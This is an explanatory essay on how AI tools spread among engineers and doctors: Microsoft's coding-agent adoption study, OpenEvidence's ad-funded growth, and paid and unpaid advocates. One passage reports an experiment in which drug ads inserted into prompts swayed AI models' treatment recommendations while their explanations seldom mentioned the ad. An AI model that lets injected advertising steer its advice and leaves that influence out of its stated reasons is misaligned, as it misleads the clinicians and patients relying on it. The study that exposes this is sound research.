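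Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using particular contacts instead of a group average, and by relating a person's adoption to what those contacts did earlier. Iyengar and colleagues did both, and only three of the 234 ties between doctors in their survey ran in both directions, so a doctor's own behaviour was unlikely to influence her contacts and then, through them, herself. But looking at earlier behaviour doesn't rule out homophily. If two like-minded friends would each have adopted a tool anyway, one will usually do it first, and the other will seem to have copied the first.

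Researchers can also ask people why they adopted a tool. For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed 17 Chinese digital painters, four of whom dropped out, from 2021 to 2025. They found that peer pressure often led to "reluctant adoption" of AI. Unlike usage records, interviews can reveal this kind of motive. But people don't always know what influenced them, and 17 painters are too few to show how common the motive is.

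### Coding agents at Microsoft

Microsoft's records are far more detailed than three days of prescriptions a month. In July 2026, three of the company's researchers published *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of tens of thousands of its engineers. The study covers Copilot CLI, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Both are coding agents, programs that can write, run and correct code with little supervision. Engineers start them by typing in a text window called the command line.

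The adoption analysis covered only Copilot CLI. The researchers started with everyone at Microsoft who had a software engineer's job title, then removed anyone who had ever had access to Claude Code or had used Copilot CLI before January 5, 2026. Every engineer who remained could have tried the tool. Studies that look for traces of AI in public code can't identify such a group, because an engineer who leaves no trace may still be using AI.

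They then followed these engineers week by week until April 29. For each engineer who had not yet tried Copilot CLI, they modelled the probability P of a first use in that week:

log(P/(1 − P)) = week + division + personal factors + colleagues' use

The quantity P/(1 − P) is the odds. The term for the week accounts for anything that affected the whole company at once, such as a holiday or an announcement, and the term for the division accounts for lasting differences between large parts of the company. The personal factors were seniority, years at Microsoft, how much code the engineer had been producing, and earlier use of the Copilot assistant built into code editors. The researchers measured colleagues' use over the previous 14 days separately for the engineers who regularly exchanged code reviews with that person, for everyone under the same manager's manager, and for the direct manager.

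They modeled retention separately, defining it as using the tool on at least five of the 14 days starting with the first use.

| Engineer's situation | Compared with | Odds of trying | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of the wider group used it | Nobody in the group used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | Manager did not | +82% | +22% |
| A quarter or more of review partners used it | No review partner used it | +54% | Similar rise |
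| Used Copilot in the editor on more than 60 days | Never used it there | +83% | 12–15% lower |
| Merged code often before the rollout | Produced none | +34% | +31% |

An increase of 216 percent means the odds were 3.16 times as high. If 3 percent of engineers with no colleagues using the tool tried it in a given week, about 9 percent of otherwise similar engineers in high-use groups would try it. Seniority and years of service made much less difference than colleagues' use of the tool.

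Colleagues' use was less strongly linked to whether engineers kept using the tool, except among review partners. Engineers who already used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to stay with it, perhaps because they could go back to a familiar one. A manager who counts how many people have tried a tool may therefore learn little about how many find it worth using.

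Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that first use spread mainly through social networks, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate peer influence from homophily. To see how much this could matter, suppose that nobody influences anybody, but some groups consist entirely of enthusiasts, who each have a 9 percent chance of trying the tool in any week, and others entirely of sceptics, who each have a 3 percent chance. The enthusiasts' groups soon fill up with users, and the engineers in them who haven't yet tried the tool have about 3.2 times the sceptics' odds of doing so, which is roughly the ratio the researchers found. Real groups are more mixed, and the researchers' model already adjusts for earlier use of AI, so homophily would have to be strong to explain the whole effect, though it could easily explain part of it.

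The pattern in the table is also a reason for caution. Engineers' use was much less strongly linked to use by their review partners than to use in the wider group. If personal recommendation were the main cause, one might expect the opposite, because review partners read each other's code and are well placed to recommend a tool. People under the same senior manager share budgets, training and instructions, and controlling for Microsoft's broad divisions would not remove differences between senior managers' groups. On the other hand, Burt would probably not have been surprised that engineers follow people in similar positions more closely than the people they talk to.

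Some of the influence may also be useful. Engineers said in a survey that they had used the agents to build tools and write documentation for their teams, which could give colleagues a good reason to try the agents too.

The researchers work for a company that sells AI tools, encourages its own staff to use them and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They disclose this and acknowledge that it may have shaped their questions and interpretation. They advise other organisations to make colleagues' use of the tools visible. That advice assumes that seeing colleagues use a tool causes people to adopt it, which the study could not establish.

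An experiment could establish whether engineers copy each other. A company could hold a lottery to decide which engineers get a new tool a month before everyone else. By chance, some of the remaining engineers would have several early users among their review partners and others would have none. If researchers compared remaining engineers with the same number of review partners, homophily could not explain a difference in adoption, because the lottery would have picked the early users regardless of their tastes. The field experiments that Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite did assign AI tools to developers at random, but they measured the effect on the developers' own work, not on whether their colleagues adopted the tools.

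### Whether the early users produced more

If the coding agents make engineers more productive, copying an early user may be sensible. Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured output by counting merged *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes that an engineer proposes and the team accepts into the shared code. This part of the study covers both Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

They took active engineers who had used either tool in the week of January 5 and estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without it. They based the estimate on engineers who never used the tools, whose output they had matched to the adopters' over the previous 15 months. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24 percent more than the estimate, with a 95 percent interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a decline small enough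 to be noise. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

That check makes it unlikely that the method produces false gains. It can't rule out that people took up a coding agent in the first week of January because they were about to start a large coding project. These early users were also some of the keenest, so colleagues who follow them may gain less.

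A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15 percent more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50 percent more when they used it on five or more days. The researchers treat this as an association, since engineers may use agents most when their tasks are easier. Holidays could also contribute, because an engineer who is away uses no agent and merges little.

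The same method gave a gain of 25 percent for weeks with any use of Copilot CLI and 11 percent for Claude Code. This result favours the employer's own product. The researchers suggest that engineers may use the two tools for different tasks, or that Microsoft may have fitted its tool more closely to how its engineers work.

A count of merged pull requests comes from real work, so it is better evidence than a testimonial or a benchmark score. But an engineer can raise the count by splitting work into smaller pieces. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed drawbacks such as more complicated code, and they did not measure failures or security flaws after release. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the quality of the software the pressing open question and write that the field still has no agreed way to measure it.

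## Free access and advertising: how OpenEvidence reached most American doctors

American doctors mostly signed up for OpenEvidence on their own, whereas Microsoft's engineers got their coding agents from their employer. Some hospitals found out only later that their doctors were using the app. *Have a thorny medical question?*, a New York Times report that the Miami Herald reprinted in June 2026, describes a night shift in the summer of 2025 when a patient with puzzling symptoms came to Nicholas Gavin, an emergency physician at Mount Sinai in New York. Within seconds, the two medical students and the junior doctor beside him were consulting OpenEvidence. That year Mount Sinai's executives met the company's leaders and learned that a third of the health system's 9,000 doctors were already regular users.

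The entrepreneur Daniel Nadler founded OpenEvidence in 2022, and the app came out in 2024. "We treated physicians like consumers," he told the Times. Investors valued the company at $15 billion in September 2026, according to *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article that draws on the Financial Times. The company had raised almost $1 billion in 18 months, so investors as well as advertisers have been paying for the answers doctors get for free.

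### Signing up without the hospital

To open an account, a doctor enters her National Provider Identifier, or NPI, a number that the US government issues to clinicians. This is a weak identity check, since anyone can look up a doctor's number in a public registry. In October 2026, OpenEvidence and its competitor Doximity settled a legal fight that included accusations of doctor impersonation, according to Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. But the NPI requirement shuts out some people who could usefully examine the tool. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian with no NPI, who complains that she can't assess the tool's sources or the precision of its searches.

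A doctor pays nothing for OpenEvidence, so nobody at her hospital has to approve a purchase. The company tells her not to enter anything that identifies a patient, so the hospital doesn't have to share records or sign a privacy contract. The app runs on her own phone, so the IT department has nothing to install or inspect.

A doctor can use OpenEvidence without her employer's knowledge or oversight, which the Times calls "shadow AI". This leaves her largely responsible for protecting her patients' privacy. In 2025 OpenEvidence still warned on its website that HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, did not cover users' questions, and that users were responsible for leaving out protected information. By June 2026 the app complied with HIPAA, according to the Miami Herald, but the company was still telling doctors to leave out identifying details.

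Free access probably matters less than it seems. UpToDate, the reference work that many doctors used before, costs about $500 per user, according to Sacra's *OpenEvidence monetizes physician attention*, but the hospital normally pays. A doctor whose hospital subscribes can use either tool for free. For her, the main difference is that she can use OpenEvidence whatever the hospital decides to buy. Free access matters more to a doctor in a small practice who would have to pay for UpToDate herself.

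Free access alone does not make a tool popular. ChatGPT also has a free version, but in a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service for doctors, 45 percent used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. OpenEvidence's licensed journals and focus on clinicians probably explain much of that gap. Stenlund also attributes the company's growth to recommendations between doctors. Robert Wachter, a physician in San Francisco, told WYSU (2026), a public radio station, that he had seen his colleagues take up the tool within months. "I use it all the time," he said. "We all do." Because the app is free, a doctor who hears a colleague praise it can try it before her next patient.

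### What a hospital checks before it buys

An *ambient scribe*, AI software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, usually reaches doctors by a different route. It records patients' voices and puts text into their records, so it's hard to use without the hospital's cooperation. Abridge, one of the main suppliers, works with more than 300 health systems, according to Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*. Hospitals differ in how carefully they buy software, but the two routes typically compare like this:

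| | Ambient scribe that a hospital buys | Chatbot that a doctor signs up for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Managers, often with a committee of clinicians | The doctor |
| Cost | The hospital pays and has to justify the expense | Advertisers and investors pay |
| Patient privacy | A contract binds the supplier | The doctor leaves out identifying details |
| Computer security | The IT department reviews the link to patient records | There is no link to review |
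| First use | Often a pilot in a few departments | Any patient, on the same day |
| Complaints | The hospital can collect them and cancel the contract | The doctor can tell the company or stop using the tool |

Most of these checks concern money, privacy and security. None would reveal that a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and a hospital can complete all of them without learning whether a tool improves patients' health. So the tools hospitals buy can go untested, just as free tools can.

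But a hospital that buys a tool has the power to ask for evidence. A health system with 9,000 doctors can refuse to sign until the supplier shows its error rates, and it can try the tool in two departments first and compare them with the rest. If ten doctors report the same mistake, somebody may notice the pattern. A doctor who signs up alone can only accept the tool as it is or do without it, and she usually won't hear about mistakes that other doctors have found.

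### Who uses it and what they ask

The *JAMA* study of October 2026 is the fullest account of OpenEvidence's growth as a free service. It covers 952,008 verified clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who asked about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic. The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 in that period, an average increase of 30 percent a month.

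The United States has roughly a million practising physicians, so a little over half have tried OpenEvidence. Stenlund puts the share at nearly two-thirds. But the *JAMA* total counts physicians who have tried the tool, whether or not they kept using it, and the monthly figure includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who asked the most questions per month.

Young doctors use OpenEvidence most. Physicians within ten years of graduation had a share of the platform's use about two and a half times their share of the workforce, and for doctors still in training the ratio was 1.84. These doctors can't yet compare an answer with decades of cases, as an older doctor can. The editorial that *JAMA* published with the study asks whether AI summaries reinforce young doctors' learning or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning, and nobody has the data to answer that question.

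The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by purpose. Harvard Medical School reports that 51.9 percent concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1 percent of physicians' questions and diagnosis only 13.9 percent, according to the article *OpenEvidence* on the French-language site iamedicale. Its author, Jean Gabriel Jeannot, points out that most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam questions, so doctors learn least from them about their most common use of the tool.

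Of all specialties, emergency physicians had the highest share of questions outside their own field, at 88 percent. That figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Emergency physicians routinely treat heart attacks, broken bones and poisonings, so a question about the heart may count as outside their field even though it is part of their normal work. The same figure would be more worrying for dermatologists.

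Three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal also has a tie to the company because the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. Researchers probably could not have obtained the records without the company's help. But the company also decides who else may study them, so an outside researcher looking for harmful answers would need its permission.

### Doctors say they want validation

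In January and early February 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians about AI. The summary of the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that over 80 percent use it professionally. But in the detailed results, 72 percent of the physicians who answered that question had brought at least one use of AI into their practice. The AMA reached 81 percent by adding the 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

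Even 72 percent is a large rise from 48 percent in 2024, though the AMA had lengthened its list of possible uses from 15 to 17 and changed how it handled doctors who were unsure. The most common use, summarising medical research and standards of care, rose from 13 to 39 percent. This is also what OpenEvidence mainly does.

The AMA also asked what would help doctors adopt AI, and 88 percent said validation of safety and efficacy was important. If the same doctors answered both questions, at least 60 percent of them already use AI and consider validation important. These positions can be consistent, since a doctor may use AI only for summaries and read the cited papers herself before changing a treatment, or she may want validation before using it for more.

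A doctor also can't run a trial on her own, and refusing a free tool would do little to make the company run one. In the same survey, 85 percent of doctors wanted to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice or to be responsible for it. With free access, each doctor has that responsibility but lacks the evidence she would need to decide well.

### Who pays for the answers

OpenEvidence shows advertisements, many of them from drug companies, during the roughly five seconds a doctor waits for an answer. A drug company may pay a great deal to reach a doctor while she is deciding what to prescribe. Sacra puts the price at $70 to $150 per thousand views. Doximity also takes targeted drug advertisements, but UpToDate does not, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*.

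The company told the Times that physicians see advertisements on only 5 percent of their questions. This is hard to reconcile with its expected advertising revenue, which Stenlund reports as $400 million to $500 million for 2026. Stenlund also reports 42 million questions in a single month, a rate of about 500 million a year. If 5 percent of those, or 25 million, carried advertisements, advertisers would have to pay at least $16 per question to produce that revenue, about a hundred times Sacra's highest price of 15 cents. Even if every question carried an advertisement at that price, revenue would be only about $75 million a year.

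Prices may have risen since Sacra made its estimate, when the company earned $50 million a year. A single question may come with several advertisements, and other clinicians may see more of them than physicians do. But until the company explains how it calculates the 5 percent figure, that figure is not good evidence that doctors see little advertising.

OpenEvidence (2024) states in a public policy that the systems that produce answers and display advertisements are "fully unconnected", that advertisers can never influence an answer, and that it marks advertisements clearly. It refuses some kinds of advertising, such as for tobacco, and can reject any other. But it makes advertisers responsible for the accuracy of their own claims, and it can change the policy at any time. The policy doesn't mention any outside audit.

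### The drug-advertisement experiment

Researchers at Mount Sinai tested what happens without such a separation. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes their paper, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They asked AI models to choose treatments for 33 clinical cases written by physicians, sometimes placing a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The patient and the available treatments stayed the same. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the advertisement and 47.6 percent with it.

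The twelve models were versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude from February 2026. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), another article on iamedicale, the advertisement raised the share by more than 20 percentage points in the three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. The share went from 0 to 100 percent in four combinations of case and model, two of which involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

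A doctor would have trouble noticing the influence. The models' free-text explanations of their choice mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9 percent of responses. Explanations that favoured the advertised drug repeated 52.7 percent of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4 percent in other responses. The models' stated confidence did not change.

The results are less alarming for patients than the headline figure suggests, because the advertisements mostly shifted the models' choices among drugs that were all medically appropriate. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The main harm might therefore be that patients pay more, if the advertised drug is more expensive, though one appropriate drug can still suit a particular patient better than another. The researchers did not study whether real doctors would follow the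 models' advice or what would happen to their patients.

They did not test OpenEvidence either. In the experiment, the advertisement was part of the text the model read before answering. If OpenEvidence's systems are as separate as the company says, its model never reads the advertisements, so they can't influence its answers in this way. The findings matter more for a general chatbot whose maker puts advertisements into the conversation. OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to bring advertising to ChatGPT, and by November US health systems could buy advertisements there, as Pennic (2026) reported in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*.

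Outsiders could check OpenEvidence's claim for fairly little money. They could ask the same treatment questions many times during an advertising campaign and again after it ended, and see whether the recommendations changed. The evidence on a drug can also change over time, so they should ask about similar drugs with no campaign for comparison. They would need help from clinicians with NPIs, or from the company.

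Separating the two systems would still leave the doctor exposed to advertising. If she sees an advertisement and then reads an answer that lists four acceptable drugs, she may pick the one she just saw advertised. Drug advertising raised this problem before AI. Lederle's purchases of magazine advertising predicted when Illinois doctors took up tetracycline. An advertisement shown while a doctor is choosing a drug could plausibly work better than one in last month's journal.

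Wanjek (2026) reports in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* that five leading AI models preferred familiar drug brands to alternatives with the same active ingredient, even with no advertisement in the conversation. In a simulation, these choices substantially raised spending on medicines. The models probably favour well-known brands because those brands appear more often in their training text. Drawing on licensed medical journals should reduce this bias, but drug companies pay for many of the trials those journals publish.

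American doctors must keep earning education credits, and OpenEvidence lets them earn some for the questions they ask at work. In *Are physicians easy prey*, the publisher EBSCO objects that putting advertising next to credit-earning material revives a practice that medicine seemed to have abandoned. EBSCO has an interest in the argument because it sells a competing reference tool. But the objection is reasonable, since doctors who need credits have an extra reason to use the platform and see more advertisements as they earn them.

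### Free tools for students and open-source developers

OpenEvidence's competitors now also market directly to doctors. Doximity, an online network for physicians, bought an AI company that summarises medical research. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians in the spring of 2026. If several such tools are free, a company that spends two years on a trial before launching its own may find that doctors already use another.

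In law and software, companies more often give a tool away in the hope of selling it later. Law students in the United States have long had free access to the big legal databases, and in 2024 LexisNexis began including its AI research assistant. A student who learned to research with one product is likely to want it at her first firm. Law school is a fairly safe place to try the tool, because her mistakes affect her grade rather than a client's case. But her professors mark the finished memo and may not find out whether she could have written it without help.

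When GitHub put its Copilot coding assistant on sale in 2022, it made the tool free for verified students and for the maintainers of popular open-source projects. Maintainers decide which changes go into software that anyone may use and modify. They often influence other programmers' opinions, and their decisions can affect thousands of companies that build products on one project. A security flaw that a maintainer misses can spread to all those products. But strangers can read open-source code and report its flaws, whereas almost nobody outside the consulting room sees the answer a chatbot gave a doctor.

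### The case for free access

The best argument for free access is that some doctors would otherwise have nothing comparable. OpenEvidence says advertising lets it serve small practices and rich institutions equally. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, told the Times that he was an AI skeptic but now treats the app as "a consultant, a thought partner". A doctor in a large teaching hospital can ask a specialist down the corridor, but one in a small town may have to choose between the chatbot, a general search engine and her memory. The chatbot could easily be the safest of these, even if it makes mistakes.

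That argument applies mainly within the United States. *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, by Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, notes that the free service is for health professionals registered there, so it does little for doctors in poor countries, who may have the fewest specialists to ask. In April 2026 the company also withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom, citing uncertainty about how the EU's AI law would treat it.

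In December 2026 OpenEvidence also offered every US health system and practice a version that connects to patient records, with no licence or integration fees, as Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*. It comes with a privacy contract between the company and the institution, so hospitals regain some of the control they lost when doctors signed up on their own. The contract doesn't make the answers more accurate, though, and managers may skip questions about a free product that they would ask about an expensive one.

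In March 2026 Mount Sinai announced a link to OpenEvidence from its patient records but gave the company no access to the data in them. Gavin, who is also the health system's chief clinical innovation officer, said access might come later, after rigorous testing. Within six months of the launch at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, more than 60 percent of questions there were drawing on the patient's record. Giving the chatbot access to records exposes more private information, but it could also let a hospital match the chatbot's answers with what later happened to the patients. A doctor using the free app on her phone could do this for only a few of her own patients.

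## Influencers, in-house champions and paid advocates

A doctor has no time to test every new AI tool, so she relies on people whose judgment she trusts. A person whom many colleagues trust can influence all of them at once, as in the two-step flow. Researchers have tested this influence in randomised trials, though with medical guidelines rather than AI. Some companies now pay professionals to recommend their AI tools.

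### Opinion leaders on the maternity ward

In the 1980s, Canadian doctors often performed another caesarean section on women who had already had one, although a national guideline recommended that more of these women try labour. Jonathan Lomas and colleagues tried to change this in a randomised trial in 16 Ontario community hospitals, published in 1991. In eight hospitals, doctors got only a copy of the guideline and a letter urging them to follow it. In four, the doctors agreed on criteria for a caesarean, checked their records against them and discussed the results every three months. In the other four, a local opinion leader promoted the guideline.

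The leaders' work was fairly ordinary, as Lundgren, Smith and colleagues (2015) describe it in their review of such trials. Each leader sent colleagues a binder about the guideline, then two information sheets on points that might worry them. The leaders also hosted a meeting with an expert speaker and kept a log of their conversations with colleagues for a year. The review *Adjunct clinical interventions that influence vaginal birth after cesarean rates* gives the results:

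| Method | Hospitals | Women with a previous caesarean | Tried labour | Gave birth vaginally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline by post | 8 | 1,233 | 28.3% | 14.5% |
| Audit and feedback | 4 | 524 | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| Opinion leader | 4 | 739 | 38.2% | 25.3% |

About 187 of the 739 women in the opinion leaders' hospitals gave birth vaginally, compared with the roughly 107 expected at the rate of the hospitals that got only the guideline. The audits took far more work than a letter but had no detectable benefit.

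Four hospitals is a small sample. Each leader also came with a binder and an expert speaker, so the trial can't separate the leader's influence from the effect of those aids. The whole trial involved only 76 doctors, fewer than five per hospital. Each leader had to persuade a handful of close colleagues, which is very different from addressing 100,000 strangers on Instagram.

Later trials suggest the result was fairly typical. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers 24 randomised trials and was written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In the 18 trials with comparable data, opinion leaders raised the share of cases in which professionals followed recommended practice by a median of 10.8 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 3.5 to 14.6 points. When leaders worked alone and the comparison group received no intervention,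 the median gain was about 9 points, but some trials found no gain. Only three trials reported patient outcomes, and the reviewers considered that evidence too weak to support a conclusion.

These trials tested whether leaders could get colleagues to follow practices already supported by evidence. A leader who recommends an untested chatbot may be just as persuasive. Even the guideline on births involved a trade-off. Lundgren and colleagues cite an analysis of 203 studies that found 1.34 maternal deaths per 10,000 planned repeat caesareans and 0.38 per 10,000 planned vaginal births. But 13 babies per 10,000 died with planned vaginal birth, compared with 5 with a repeat caesarean. The opinion leaders changed what doctors did. Lomas and colleagues found no harm from their methods, but 739 women were far too few to reveal a difference of eight deaths in 10,000, so only much larger studies could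 show whether the change was good.

Opinion leaders seem to have less influence when a treatment is risky. Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) found that opinion leaders, together with feedback on performance, sped up the use of aspirin and beta-blockers after heart attacks but did not increase the use of clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause dangerous bleeding, in elderly patients. The doctors may have had good reasons to withhold these drugs, since nearly two-thirds of the eligible patients who went without them were over 85, had other severe illnesses or arrived late. If perceived risk limits a leader's influence, it will do little to slow the spread of a chatbot that seems harmless to try.

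### Enthusiasts

Many advocates recommend a tool just because they like it. Jess Domingo, a medical student at Washington State University, learned of OpenEvidence from a physician's Instagram reel. In early 2025 she recommended it to other students in an article, *OpenEvidence*, for which she says she received no payment. Her readers could try the tool that day, and neither they nor the people recommending it needed to know how often it was wrong.

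Famous users can reach many more people. Robert Wachter, a San Francisco physician, told a radio station that he and his colleagues all use OpenEvidence. He chairs a large university department of medicine and has written a book about AI in health care. OpenEvidence quoted him in a 2025 funding announcement calling it "my preferred platform", and MedCity News (2026) lists him among its notable users. His opinion deserves some weight because he uses the tool in his work and has studied the subject. But a senior physician is unusually good at spotting a bad answer, so the tool may be safer when he uses it than when a new doctor follows his example.

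In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who is well known among programmers, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X. He meant letting an AI write software and accepting its changes without reading them, and he suggested it for throwaway weekend projects. Many people who repeated the phrase left out that qualification, which was the part of his post most relevant to safety.

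### Champions inside a hospital or firm

A *champion* is an employee whom a hospital or law firm appoints to encourage colleagues to use a tool and help them with it. Champions resemble the opinion leaders in the trials, but they may have less influence. Most of the trials in the Cochrane review found their leaders by asking professionals whom they turned to for advice. A manager may instead appoint the person who is keenest on technology, and Rogers found that peers often distrust such people's judgment. Volunteers may also lack influence, since doctors' ratings of their own influence in the study of the antiviral drug matched their colleagues' ratings only loosely.

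At Microsoft, engineers whose managers used the coding agent were much more likely to try it but only somewhat more likely to keep using it. Those managers weren't appointed champions, but if their example caused the difference, champions may also be better at getting people to try a tool than at finding out whether it is worth keeping.

A champion has a big advantage over an online influencer because colleagues can come back to her with problems. A lawyer can show her champion a citation that the tool invented, and the champion can warn everyone else the same afternoon. The champion also knows which clients forbid AI on their work. But if her managers have already paid for the tool and judge her by how many people use it, she has a reason to play down its faults. Flodgren and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain the occasional negative results in their review, since leaders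 may have favoured some outcomes at the expense of others.

Training could help AI champions check the tools they promote. *Implementation and evaluation of nonclinical interventions for appropriate use of cesarean section* describes a planned study in low- and middle-income countries in which colleagues and local authorities choose one respected obstetrician in each hospital. These obstetricians get five days of training, including a day on auditing medical records, and then start audits in their own hospitals. A hospital could train an AI champion in the same way, with a day on how to take a random sample of a chatbot's answers and check them.

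### Ambassadors and paid creators

In July 2026 Doximity began recruiting clinicians to promote Doximity Ask, its AI tool for clinical questions. According to *Doximity Social Media Ambassador Program* (Blau, 2026), ambassadors make one video about the tool every other month and put a personal link to it on their profile. In return they get a stipend for each three-month term, a $10 gift card for every new clinician they bring in, and branded scrubs. Doximity's key measure of success is how many new clinicians try the tool. The gift cards reward adoption, regardless of whether clinicians keep using the tool or its answers are accurate.

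The $10 gift card is probably a bargain for Doximity. OpenEvidence's expected advertising revenue for 2026 is roughly $600 per monthly user. If a clinician is worth even a tenth of that to Doximity, that is still about six times the value of the card.

The publisher Elsevier has recruited hospital residents, doctors still in training, to promote its product ClinicalKey AI. Its advertisement for the role, *Medical Resident Ambassador (MD or DO)*, asks for about five hours a month. Residents share the product with colleagues, record a testimonial and co-host an event about how they benefit from it. They receive money and three to six months of free access. Other residents may mistake an ambassador for an enthusiast or a champion appointed by the hospital.

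Makers of general AI tools pay much larger sums. Google and Microsoft have paid some content creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to a CNBC report cited in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). Many of these campaigns are aimed at the general public, including one in which a creator asks Microsoft's Copilot about dating and credit card debt (Fortune, 2025). But some promote professional tools. The creator Megan Lieu said her biggest sponsorship was with Anthropic, according to Aftermath's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*. MEXC's *Tech companies increase spending to dominate social media* (2026) identifies the product as Claude Code, the coding agent. Some creators refuse such deals, including one who told CNBC that he couldn't support something that would make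 it harder for ordinary people to earn a living.

Paid advocates can also make a tool look more widely trusted than it is. Suppose an engineer tries a coding agent after three people she follows recommend it. If the same company paid all three, she has not heard three independent opinions.

OpenEvidence stated in its July 2026 press release that it has "never paid, incentivized, or compensated a single physician to use it". This statement covers only use of the product, so it would be true even if the company paid physicians for advice or promotion. Antonio Forte, a Mayo Clinic surgeon, describes the tool's benefits in Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025), which identifies him as one of the company's medical advisers. The claim that OpenEvidence has never "incentivized" use is debatable, since doctors can earn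 education credits they need by asking it questions.

Professional societies can also lend a tool credibility. The Massachusetts Medical Society's *MMS Corporate Supporter* page describes OpenEvidence to members in almost the same words as the company's press releases. According to the page, millions of health professionals trust the tool, although the *JAMA* study counted fewer than a million users by June 2026. Members could easily mistake the company's description for the society's own assessment.

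### Doctors paid to endorse drugs and devices

The closest measured parallel comes from drugs and medical devices. In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Persaud and colleagues searched X for posts from 2022 in which physicians endorsed a drug or device, then looked the physicians up in Open Payments, a federal database of payments from drug and device companies. They found 28 endorsers, who had received a total of $1.4 million from companies in 2022, as MDedge (2024) reports. The manufacturers of the endorsed products had paid 26 of them a total of $713,976. Of that, $492,098 went to 24 physicians in payments connected with the product they endorsed.

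Nine of the 28 did not disclose that the posts were sponsored. Companies also posted physicians' testimonials on their own accounts, and 8 of 17 did not mention that the manufacturer was paying the physician. Most of the endorsers weren't leading experts. Half had published no research related to the product, and 19 had an h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work, below 20.

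The study doesn't imply that 93 percent of doctors who praise a product online are taking money for it. The researchers looked for posts that read like endorsements, so they would have missed many casual remarks by unpaid users. The 28 doctors are also a tiny share of the physicians on X. But Aaron Mitchell, one of the researchers, told MDedge that each endorsement appeared dozens or hundreds of times, and that for months he saw the same one whenever he opened the app.

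It is harder to tell whether money changes what doctors say. *Industry Payments and Sentiments Toward Robotic Surgery Among US Physicians* (Loh, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used software to score the tone of 4,362 posts on a scale from −1 to 1. Surgeons who had taken money from the maker of a surgical robot averaged 0.12, compared with 0.10 for those who had not, which is no real difference. Among the eight most highly paid surgeons with posts from both before and after their first payment, the median score rose from −0.08 to 0.10. Eight people are too few to settle the question, and the company may have paid surgeons who were already starting to like the robot. The scoring is also crude. The software gave a negative score to a surgeon's remark that a tumour was in a "tough spot", which was not a criticism of the robot.

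The evidence that payments change what doctors prescribe is stronger. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* summarises earlier research in which doctors who took a company's money were consistently more likely to prescribe its drugs, and several studies strongly suggest that the payments were the cause. But that research concerns the paid doctors' own patients, not the people who read their posts.

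None of these studies measured whether an influencer's posts led other professionals to adopt an AI tool. Doximity can count the clinicians who arrive through each ambassador's link, but some of them would have found the tool anyway. The company could measure the effect better by showing the videos in some randomly chosen cities first and comparing sign-ups there with sign-ups in the other cities.

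### What advocates have to disclose

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides apply to doctors, lawyers and engineers as well as celebrities. Endorsers must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that their audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much it trusts the endorsement. Payment counts, and so can free products, trips and early access. The guides set out how the commission interprets the law against deceptive advertising, which it can enforce against both the company and the endorser. Doximity's ambassadors have this duty to disclose, although the company's announcement doesn't mention it.

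Under the guides, experts must also meet a higher standard than ordinary users. Someone who endorses a product as an expert must have examined it as thoroughly as other experts would think necessary to support the claim. A few weeks of satisfied use is arguably not enough for a physician to tell colleagues that a chatbot's answers are trustworthy.

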